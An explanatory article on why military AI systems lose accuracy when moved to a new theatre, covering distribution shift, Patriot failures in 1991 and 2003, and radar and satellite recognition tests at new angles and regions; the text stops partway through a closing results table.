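# Retraining and re-testing military AI systems before they are moved to a new theatre

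## What changes when a military AI system is moved to a new theatre

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out objects in imagery, guide weapons and advise people who choose targets or plan operations. Most of these systems use machine learning. Engineers collect examples with the right answers attached, instead of writing rules for telling a tank from a lorry. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match those answers. How well the model works afterwards depends on how closely the things in front of its sensor resemble the examples.

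An operational theatre is the region where a force operates, including its terrain, climate, civilian life, allies and enemy. Redeployment means moving a system that is already in service to a different theatre, or giving it a different mission, whether or not its software has changed. The data in the new theatre may differ from the data that engineers used to train or test the system. This difference is called distribution shift, and the resulting change in measured performance is called performance drift.

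The US Department of Defense reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office. The uses that the auditors examined included automatic target recognition and Maven, which the department began in 2017. Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video so that commands can locate them. It is a decision-support system, which means it advises people and does not itself use force.

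### Test and evaluation

Testing measures what a system does, and evaluation assesses whether that is good enough for its intended use. The National Academies' 2023 report *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (DAF is the Department of the Air Force) describes the two stages of testing that the US Air Force has traditionally used. Developmental testing checks the system against its technical specifications. Operational testing then measures whether representative personnel can accomplish the mission with the system in the environment where the service plans to use it, so a pass holds for that environment.

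Evaluators test a learned model by running it on examples kept back from the developers and counting the errors. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, explains that the error on this test set estimates the error in the field only if the set resembles the field. The set has to cover the size, colour and material of the targets, the position and sensitivity of the sensor, background clutter, time of day and weather, with conditions represented in proportion to how likely they are there. The report also says that evaluators must tell operators under which conditions they tested the model.

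Those conditions make up the operating envelope, the stated range for which there is test evidence that the system works. An aircraft's envelope can be a short list of altitudes, speeds and permissible weather. The aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly between tested points, and engineers can use physics to predict where it will not, for instance near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why learned models lack such a clear envelope. A small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, so failures are scattered across the whole range of conditions, and no theory predicts where. Testers who interpolate between test points tend to overestimate how predictable the system is, because a learned model's envelope is closer to a list of tested conditions than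 to a range within which the system works everywhere.

### Moving a model unchanged or retraining it first

Commanders can send a system to a new theatre as it is, or engineers can retrain it first. Retraining means changing the system's learned parameters using new data, such as images from that theatre.

If nobody touches the model, every earlier test result is still correct for the conditions in which testers obtained it. What is missing is any result for the new ones. It is an easy gap to overlook, since the code, the version number and the test report are the same as before. (Whether a move alone makes a system a changed one in law is a matter for the American directive on autonomous weapons.)

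Retraining may improve performance in the new theatre, but it makes earlier test results less useful because they come from a model with different parameters. The retrained model may have lost some ability that the earlier one had, and a regression test checks for such losses. The National Academies committee wanted testers to evaluate a retrained model under both the previous conditions and the newly observed ones.

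The Department of Defense's guidebook defines regression testing more broadly, as testing that follows a change in design or in the mission environment and uses inputs for which testers already have results. Under this definition, a move can call for a regression test even when the software stays the same. But running old inputs through an unaltered model will mostly reproduce the old answers. Re-evaluation after a move (repeating all or part of test and evaluation because the system or its surroundings have changed) needs data from the new theatre in either case.

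### What differs in the new theatre

Terrain and weather change both the background and how the target looks. The National Academies chapter *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives the example of a model trained without data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. Heavy rain and fog distort sensor data. The sensor may also be a different one, with its own pattern of noise, or the aircraft carrying it may fly higher and view everything from a steeper angle.

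A recognition model must reject the civilian traffic in the new theatre, from fishing boats to farm machinery. The enemy may have equipment that is not in the training data, and may use camouflage, concealment and deception. A model trained only on the home force's equipment may also misclassify allied vehicles.

Other differences do not appear in the model's inputs. Many forward units lack the high-bandwidth links that commercial systems for retraining and updating models depend on, so a system that needs regular updates from home may receive them late. Operators differ too. *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports an example that Josh Wallin gave at the launch of *Safe and Effective* (2025), his report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research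 agency, beat a human pilot in simulation. In a real aircraft with a safety pilot on board, test pilots shut it off because of the same novel behaviour that had excited its developers.

When the rules of engagement (the orders that state when a military may use force) change, evaluators have to reassess whether a system's test results are acceptable, even though the results themselves are still valid. For example, a false-alarm rate that was tolerable where an analyst had ten minutes to check each alarm may be unacceptable where a crew has only seconds.

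### When the inputs change

When a model that recognises vehicles from the air is trained mainly over desert and then used over a snow-covered forest, the images change but what counts as a tank does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines it as a situation in which the distribution of the inputs may change while the probability of each label, given the input, stays the same.

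Its effect on a headline score is simple arithmetic:

overall accuracy = sum over all conditions of (share of the condition × accuracy in that condition)

Suppose the model is right 95% of the time in desert and 70% of the time in snow. These figures are illustrative, though tests at new angles and in new regions have measured real losses in accuracy. With a mix of 90% desert and 10% snow, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. In a theatre with 20% desert and 80% snow, it is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75%, even though the model and its accuracy in each condition have not changed. If the requirement was 90% overall, the model meets it only while snow makes up no more than a fifth of the mix.

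This is a good reason to report accuracy separately for each condition, and Brown and colleagues suggest measuring performance on subsets of the test data when nobody is sure how common each condition will be. An evaluator can then recompute overall accuracy for a new mix before the system is moved. The result is less certain if the condition that will dominate the new theatre is rare in the test set. In a test set of 1,000 images with the original mix, only 100 show snow, so sampling error alone puts a margin of about nine percentage points either side of the 70% accuracy in snow. If the test set has no snow images, overall accuracy for the new mix can't be calculated.

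### When the frequency of the classes changes

Suppose a military moves a model from a front crowded with armour to a port city where almost every vehicle is civilian. Tanks and lorries look the same as before, but tanks are now rare. This is called prior probability shift, or label shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes it as a change in the class probabilities while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

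If the model detects 90% of targets and raises a false alarm on 2% of everything else, it would classify 10,000 objects in each theatre as follows:

| | One object in 10 is a target | One object in 500 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 1,000 | 20 |
| Targets detected | 900 | 18 |
| False alarms | 180 | about 200 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 83% | 8% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.2% | 98.0% |

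An operator who learned in the first theatre that an alarm usually means a target will be wrong about eleven out of twelve alarms in the second. To make 83% of alarms real targets again, with detection still at 90%, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.04%.

Meanwhile, overall accuracy goes up, because most of the model's correct answers now come from ignoring lorries. The Department of Defense illustrates this problem with a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate and useless. It therefore asks testers to look also at precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of targets found). Recall is the same in both columns of the table, but precision depends on how common targets are, so a precision figure means little without the frequency of targets in the test.

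Part of this damage can be repaired without retraining. Many models attach a confidence to each output, and calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the model is right. A change in class frequencies worsens calibration. *Shift Happens* describes how to correct the probabilities using Bayes' theorem if the new frequencies are known. In a new theatre, those frequencies come from an intelligence estimate. The correction does not make the model any better at telling a tank from a lorry, so commanders may still have to choose between more false alarms and more missed targets.

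### When the meaning of an input changes

The T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, may belong to the enemy in one theatre and to a partner in the next. A model that labels vehicles by type should still give the same answer after the move, but one that labels them hostile or friendly should now give the opposite answer for the same image. This kind of change in the relation between input and label is usually called concept shift. *Shift Happens* describes it as generally hard to adapt to, because the relation has changed in an unknown way. Reweighting old test results will not reveal the error, so someone who knows the new theatre has to relabel the data.

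A real move will usually mix all of these changes, and they are hard to separate afterwards. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), covariate shift cannot be distinguished from prior probability shift by the data alone. Fewer alarms after a move may mean fewer targets or more missed ones, and a unit has to check a sample of objects by other means to find out which.

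### Sudden shift and slow drift

Performance can also decline when a system stays in the same theatre. The National Academies committee mentions gradual changes to landscapes in satellite images and dirt that builds up on sensors. Adversaries also adapt to the tactics they face. Such drift leaves time for monitoring, which typically means comparing recent inputs with the training and test data and investigating when they diverge.

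A move changes everything at once, and the monitor has no recent inputs from the new theatre until the system is working there. By then operators may already be acting on the system's outputs. The model itself cannot be relied on to give warning either, since the committee found that models cannot robustly detect when data lie outside the range of their training. Comparing inputs also misses cases where only the meaning of an input has changed, as with the T-72s, which look exactly as they did before. Monitoring is useful after a redeployment, but it cannot replace testing beforehand.

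### Tests built for software upgraded in blocks

At the same launch in March 2025, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the Air Force used to upgrade its command and intelligence software in "blocks" every couple of years. Each block went through developmental tests, operational tests, initial fielding and follow-on fielding, where fielding means making a system available for operational use. AI updates may come within hours or days. Shanahan warned that without them, a system in a war goes stale and the adversary corrupts it, which is worse than having no AI.

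The older process relies on the product staying the same. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both enters service, and its testing ends when it reaches full operational capability, sometimes years later. The National Academies committee credited this sequence with 70 years of good results for most weapon systems but concluded that it fails for AI. The obvious problem is timing, since a six-month round of tests on a model that changes every month produces results for a version six updates old. The sequence also schedules no tests after full operational capability, even if the system is moved to a new theatre two years later.

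Automation can speed up part of the re-testing. The committee learned of a developer on Project Maven who had used automated tools to cut the evaluation of new models from months to hours. Those tools measured a model's accuracy in isolation, mostly in computer vision, and not its effect on the larger system. For systems that can kill, or whose output can lead directly to killing, the committee therefore wanted a short operational test before any substantive update was fielded, and it expected the amount of testing to depend on the size of the change. This approach is sensible for new versions, but moving an unchanged model to a new theatre doesn't count as an update, even if its data changes more than it would with a new version.

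Shanahan wondered whether units in the field might do some of the testing in wartime, perhaps with a special patch worn by people qualified to do it. The committee also saw a need for trained people who can retrain and retest models at the front. This would be faster and would help where communications are poor, but it would be hard to keep the tests independent. Brown and colleagues insist that evaluators use data that a model's developers have not seen, and a unit with a few hundred local images will want to train on all of them.

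Official guidance has moved some way towards continuous testing. The Department of Defense's *Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue while the system is in service. Test strategies must include a plan for spotting changes to the design or the environment that may require more testing. But the manual excludes generative AI, on the grounds that test procedures for it were not yet mature.

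The schedule is now tightest for generative models. The department's strategy of January 2026 calls for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary that uses the department's new name. Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the strategy also set up a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. They welcome the removal of old barriers but think the deadline defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it. Wallin worried instead that a department that tests personnel software by the standards of a weapon will be slowed down by process.

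## The Patriot air defence system in the Gulf, 1991 and 2003

The US Army has used the Patriot surface-to-air missile system since the early 1980s. Its radar detects objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them and guides missiles against those it classifies as threats. The software used in 1991 and 2003 followed rules written by programmers and did not learn from data, so it had no training set to go out of date. The system still failed with fatal results in both wars when the Army used it under conditions that its design and testing had not covered.

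### A clock error at Dhahran, 1991

Engineers originally designed Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. A battery would move often to avoid detection, so it would run for only a few hours at each site. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that in the Gulf War the Army generally kept its batteries in permanent positions and used them against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about 3,750 mph. Nobody had used Patriot against Scuds before. On 25 February 1991, the battery protecting the air base at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for over 100 hours without a restart. It failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans.

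The fault was in how the computer handled time. When the radar detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The system then processed radar returns only from a small area around that prediction, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to convert the count into seconds, in effect multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form, just as a third has none in decimals. Patriot's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits, so the computer had to cut the value short. GAO's figures imply that the missing piece was about 0.000000095. An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so the calculated time fell behind by about 0.0034 seconds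 every hour. GAO worked out how far this moved the gate:

| Hours without a restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50% or more, which happened after about 20 hours. If the shift at that point, 137 metres, was half the gate's width, the whole gate was about 275 metres across, and after 100 hours it had shifted by two and a half times its width.

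The clock errors in the table agree with the arithmetic, but the distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second, or 4,500 mph. At the 3,750 mph that GAO gives for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much. The explanation is also incomplete. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, Skeel calculated from GAO's figures that the relative error was about one part in a million at both 8 and 100 hours. A clock that slow would mismeasure the few seconds between two detections by only a few millionths of a second, because most of the accumulated error cancels when the computer subtracts one reading from the other. If the gate moved by hundreds of metres, part of the program was presumably using a more accurate time than the rest.

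The clock error was almost harmless under the conditions Patriot was designed for. After four hours of operation, it would shift the range gate by about nine metres for an aircraft flying at 1,500 mph.

### The warning from Israel

American commanders decided not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the US Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the gate after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so a simple calculation shows that the system would fail after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials had not done this calculation. The officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

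The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Army officials blamed the delay on how hard it was to arrange transport in wartime. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, instead says that the Army gave the upgrade low priority because specialists doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long. Both explanations may be true, since an upgrade that nobody considers urgent is likely to wait longer for an aircraft.

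The Army ran an endurance test after the war. Running one before deployment would have exposed the fault. Testers would have had to keep the system on for as long as a fixed site needed it, while feeding it simulated tracks at Scud speed. Twenty hours would have been enough, and they would not have had to fire a missile or understand binary fractions.

### The Tornado, March 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot did well against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, roughly 4,500 for every missile engaged, with some 60 Patriot fire units operating around them. The board concluded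 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions.

In 1991 the Patriots had moved less than their designers expected, but in 2003 some had to advance with the troops. A post-war report described by the Arms Control Association called for a system better able to travel off-road.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), reports that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement permitted.

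The classification rules used an object's flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answered an identification signal. The descending Tornado fitted these rules, which were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment should still have prevented the attack. It sends a coded signal to an aircraft, which replies automatically. The Tornado gave no encrypted reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The inquiry suspected that poor communications were partly to blame. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the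 United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them the track was friendly.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the inquiry. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, gives less than ten seconds. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi threats or false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

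The American investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found no negligence by the crew (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry listed the failed IFF as one of eight contributory factors. The British account is more useful for planning a deployment, because planners should expect equipment failures across 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

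To expose this fault beforehand, testers could have simulated aircraft returning to coalition bases along the published routes, past a battery with only the equipment and codes it would really have. Some of the aircraft would have needed their IFF switched off. Testing this dangerous combination deliberately would have been much quicker than simulating ordinary flights at random. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in the war, or about one for every 20,000 flights, so testers would have needed some 60,000 random flights for a 95% chance of seeing even one such failure.

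These failures were rare per flight but common per engagement. Hawley counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, because it counts three incidents in twelve engagements. In one of the three, Patriot did not fire, but its radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery's radar with a missile. The percentage is high because real targets were rare, as in the example of the port city.

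### The F/A-18 and the automatic mode

After the Tornado was lost, commanders ordered units to keep launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, so that people could check the target before it fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed. Early in April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 where the missile should have been, and the pilot died.

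Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce these "ghost tracks". The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. If the radars were causing each other's errors, the operators' agreement did little to confirm that the track was a missile.

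Operational testers had been unable to reproduce this situation. *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, the Pentagon test office's assessment for 2004, explains that they had only one flight mission simulator and so could test only one battery at a time. The office's assessment for the following year, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, identifies the need for a simulation of a whole battalion with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, and recommends also testing Patriot during joint and coalition exercises.

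One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's engagement logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the airspace is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after 1991 because ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to control every step.

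More testing would have helped only if someone had acted on the results. Hawley found that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, but the Army assumed that operators would compensate and never tested whether they could. When it later tested upgraded software meant to fix the problems of 2003, similar friendly-fire incidents were still frequent. The request to release the upgrade mostly left out the problems with operators and training.

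### Programmed rules and learned models

GAO's staff could confirm the cause of the Dhahran failure by reading the program. They examined the code for tracking and engagement, down to selected machine instructions, and checked the Army's correction by doing the key calculations themselves. Once the cause is known, the effect can be written as a formula:

shift of the range gate = target speed × hours without a restart × 0.0034 seconds

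The formula for the Patriot's tracking error gives an answer for any speed and running time, including untested ones. Because the error grew in a straight line, eight hours of Israeli data were enough to predict a failure at twenty hours. No such formula exists for a learned model that begins to fail in snow. Engineers can print out all of its parameters, but they will not find a rule about snow among them. They have to find the failure by testing, and good results in light snow do not show what will happen in heavy snow.

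Engineers could read the rules that misclassified the Tornado, so before the war they could have checked them against a list of Iraq's missiles and the flight profile of a landing aircraft, and tightened them. A learned classifier has no such rules to edit, so engineers would have to retrain it and then run regression tests. Correcting the clock conversion was a much more contained change than retraining, but the Army still checked whether long running times caused other problems.

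Still, a system needs trials even when people can read its code. The ghost tracks arose between several radars, and *Machine Failing* accepts that they would have been hard to find during development. A learned model adds its own uncertainty to such problems, so testers have to examine both the model and how it works with the equipment around it.

Field recordings also matter more for a learned model. At Dhahran, engineers could reconstruct the error from the code, even though American units had recorded nothing. With a learned model, they would need the sensor inputs to find out which conditions caused the failure.

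ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) places Patriot among the forerunners of today's AI weapons. It argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that certification should reveal them before the government awards a contract. Such certification might have helped with the automatic mode, whose weaknesses came from the original concept, but it would not have prevented the deaths at Dhahran. Even with an accurate certificate for a mobile system that ran for a few hours at a time against aircraft in Europe, the Army would still have needed a new test for Saudi Arabia.

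## Recognition models tested at new angles, in new regions and in later years

Investigators reconstructed Patriot's failures after people had died, but researchers can train a recognition model under one set of conditions and test it under another to measure in advance how much accuracy it loses.

### A US Air Force test in 2021

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first used data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a second sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its own estimate was 90%.

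The public evidence for this test is an official's remarks, not a published study. Defense One's account does not give the number of images, the accuracy under the original conditions or how a right answer was defined. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the result. Testers could have separated their effects by trying all eight combinations of the two sensors, two angles and one or several missiles.

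Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that models become brittle when too much of their data comes from one vantage point. Developers of driverless cars can fix this by collecting more data. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but little from other angles, and they cannot photograph Chinese or Russian missiles whenever they like.

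### Why confidence does not give a warning

If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the outputs it gives with 90% confidence are right. If Simpson's two figures are averages over the same outputs, the program's confidence was 65 percentage points too high. An operator relying on that confidence would have expected about 10 errors in 100 outputs and found 75.

A recognition model can report high confidence in a wrong answer because of how most classifiers compute confidence. The network scores each class it knows, and a formula turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If an unfamiliar view produces a high score for the wrong class, the percentage is high too. The formula sets aside none of the 100% for objects or views unlike anything in the training data.

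Engineers can reduce a model's overconfidence by dividing all its scores by a constant chosen using labelled examples. This brings the percentages closer together but leaves the classes in the same order, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. A constant chosen in the old theatre may also be wrong in the new one. To choose it again, engineers need labelled images from the new theatre, which they can also use to measure accuracy directly.

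A test on 20 labelled images is enough to expose a gap as large as Simpson's. A model that is right 90% of the time would score ten or fewer less than once in 100,000 such tests, while a model that is right 25% of the time would almost always score ten or fewer.

Sending low-confidence outputs to an analyst and accepting the rest works only if the model's wrong answers tend to have low confidence. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests of learned models on shifted data, cites a finding that letting a classifier abstain when its confidence is low can make its accuracy on minority groups in the data even worse.

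### Radar images from new angles

Researchers have published much more detailed tests on radar images. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected by a moving aircraft, and it works at night and through cloud. The usual benchmark is MSTAR, a public set of images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released in the 1990s. It covers ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank. In the standard test, researchers train a network on images taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal (the depression angle) and test it on images taken at 15°. Modern networks score about 99%, but a two-degree change is a very mild test of a move to a new theatre.

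*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) uses a harder version, training at 17° and testing at 15°, 30° and 45°, but with only three types of vehicle. MSTAR is poorly suited to such tests. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *ATRNet-STAR* that most of MSTAR's public images are from 15° or 17°, and that some vehicles are missing at the other angles.

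Liu and colleagues, from China's National University of Defense Technology, therefore made a larger dataset. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. When all conditions appear in both the training and the test images, the best network identifies 96.4% of the vehicles. When the training images are all from 15°, accuracy falls steeply. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, repeated this test with about a third as many training images:

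| Angle of the test images, after training at 15° | Liu and colleagues, best network | Shaya |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 63.2% | 54.6% |
| 45° | 45.1% | 41.0% |
| 60° | 21.3% | 22.4% |

Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Accuracy with the larger training set was about nine points higher at 30°, four points higher at 45° and no higher at 60°. The training procedures also differed, but the pattern suggests that adding images from the old angle does little to improve recognition at a very different one.

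Shaya then trained networks on every combination of the four angles, always with 230 images per vehicle type. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Across all combinations, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° away and 26% at 45° away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. On images taken at 45°, networks trained only at 30° scored 71.0%. Replacing some of the 30° images with images from 60° gave 71.3%, while replacing some with images from 15° gave 63.9%, because the 15° images were less useful. Shaya did not test whether extra angles help when each has plenty of images.

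Accuracy depends on more than the size of the gap between training and test angles. Networks trained at 30° and tested at 45°, or the reverse, scored 71–72%, but networks trained at 45° scored only 41.6% at 60°. Shaya suggests that radar shadows and layover (the displacement of a vehicle's top towards the radar in the image) change fastest at steep angles. The geometry supports this only for layover. A 2.5-metre-tall vehicle's shadow shrinks from 9.3 to 4.3 metres between 15° and 30°, but only from 2.5 to 1.4 metres between 45° and 60°. Its layover grows by 0.8 metres over the first interval and by 1.8 metres over the second.

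The direction a vehicle faces matters at least as much. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on vehicles facing within a 60° sector and tested them on the other directions, the best network scored 29%. Changing the radar's settings lowered scores far less. The best network still scored 89% on a different frequency band and 85% on different polarisations (the orientations of the radar waves). But all these images came from the same drone project, so the results give little evidence of how the networks would perform with another manufacturer's radar or at a coarser resolution.

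### Backgrounds that give the answer away

A model may lose accuracy in a new place partly because it had relied on the background as well as the target. Shaya blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, in both training and testing, to remove the vehicle and leave only a narrow frame of ground. The network still classified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Schumacher and colleagues had warned in 2004 and 2005 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same ground clutter, and that recognition methods exploit it.

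ATRNet-STAR has the same weakness, even though it includes several scenes. A network trained on all the scenes still scored 63.3% with the vehicles removed. Shaya also trained a network only on the open scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it in a city, a factory and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8% on new images from the open scenes and 22.8% in the cluttered ones. When Shaya hid most of the background during training and testing, accuracy in the cluttered scenes rose to 30.8%. The background had therefore contributed to the errors, but hiding most of it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. Trees and buildings also hide parts of the vehicles and add their own echoes.

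The added difficulty of recognising vehicles among trees and buildings can't explain most of the loss. About four-fifths of the images in ATRNet-STAR come from the cluttered scenes, and networks that train on all the scenes score above 90% overall. That score is somewhat inflated because Liu and colleagues divided the images between training and testing at random. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so a random division puts almost the same picture in both sets. A military that tests a model on images held back at random from a single collection will get an inflated score for the same reason.

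Pretraining, or training a model on a large general collection before adapting it to a particular task, has not solved the problem, even with more radar images. SARATR-X, which its developers pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 16.8% in the new scenes in Shaya's test and 19.5% in Liu and colleagues' test. When the vehicles were removed from the images, it was four to six percentage points more accurate than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, so it was relying more on the background.

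### New images for some vehicles but not others

A force that moves to a new theatre may quickly collect images of common vehicles there but have none of the rare ones. Shaya simulated this by giving a network images of 30 vehicle types from both the old and new angles, and of the other ten from the old angle only.

Adding training images from the new angle for 30 vehicle types made the network worse at recognising the ten types that had none. With a 45° gap between the angles, accuracy on those ten fell from 22.4% to 9.0%. It fell from 41.0% to 28.7% with a 30° gap, but only from 71.0% to 68.6% with a 15° gap. The likely reason for the drop is that every training image from the new angle showed one of the 30 types, so the network learned to associate that angle with those types. At the 45° gap, it misidentified 89.5% of the images of the ten types as one of the 30.

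A single accuracy score would hide this damage. The network identified 68.6% of images of the 30 well-covered types at the new angle. If all 40 types were equally common, its overall accuracy would be about 54%, more than double the 22.4% before the new images arrived. Testers therefore need to check each vehicle type separately after a model is retrained on local data, especially types with no local images.

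Shaya describes the mistakes as confident ones, but the experiment counted only the names the network assigned, not its stated confidence. The proposed safeguard uses the radar's angle instead of confidence. The angle of an aircraft's radar is known, so software can calculate how far it is from the angle of the nearest training image of each candidate vehicle, and pass the new image to an analyst if the gap is large. This check is simple and sensible, but there is no equally simple measure of the difference between two landscapes.

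### Satellite images from other regions and later years

*WILDS* includes a satellite-image test called Functional Map of the World (FMoW). A model sorts the images into 62 kinds of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. Researchers train it on images from 2002 to 2013, test it on images from 2016 to 2018, and report its average accuracy and its accuracy in whichever of five regions it does worst in.

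The original models scored about 55% in the Americas and 33% in Africa. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also found that models generally did worst in Africa, the region with the second-fewest training images. Oceania has even fewer, so a shortage of images alone does not explain the ranking.

A regional gap in accuracy may exist partly because one region's images are harder to classify. *WILDS* separates this from the effect of the shift by changing the training data while keeping the same kind of test image. Accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% when the training data included some images from the later period, and 32.3% when it did not. The benchmark typically replaces older images with these later ones, so the training set stays about the same size. The 16-point difference therefore came from using more relevant images rather than more images, which is good evidence for retraining on recent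 local data.

Training methods designed to make models robust did not help at the time. The three that *WILDS* tested scored between 30.0% and 31.7% in the worst region, slightly below ordinary training.

Models have improved considerably since then, mainly because researchers now start from models pretrained on large image collections. Pretraining alone is not enough, though. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on captioned pictures, does poorly on FMoW until researchers fine-tune it (train it further on the task). Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, fine-tuned a large pretrained model with and without information about where each image was taken. Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen (2026), in *Proposal2Adapter*, adapted a pretrained model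 using a few unlabelled images from each new setting.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst region | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (Crasto and Rolf) | 67.1% | 47.6% | 19.5 |
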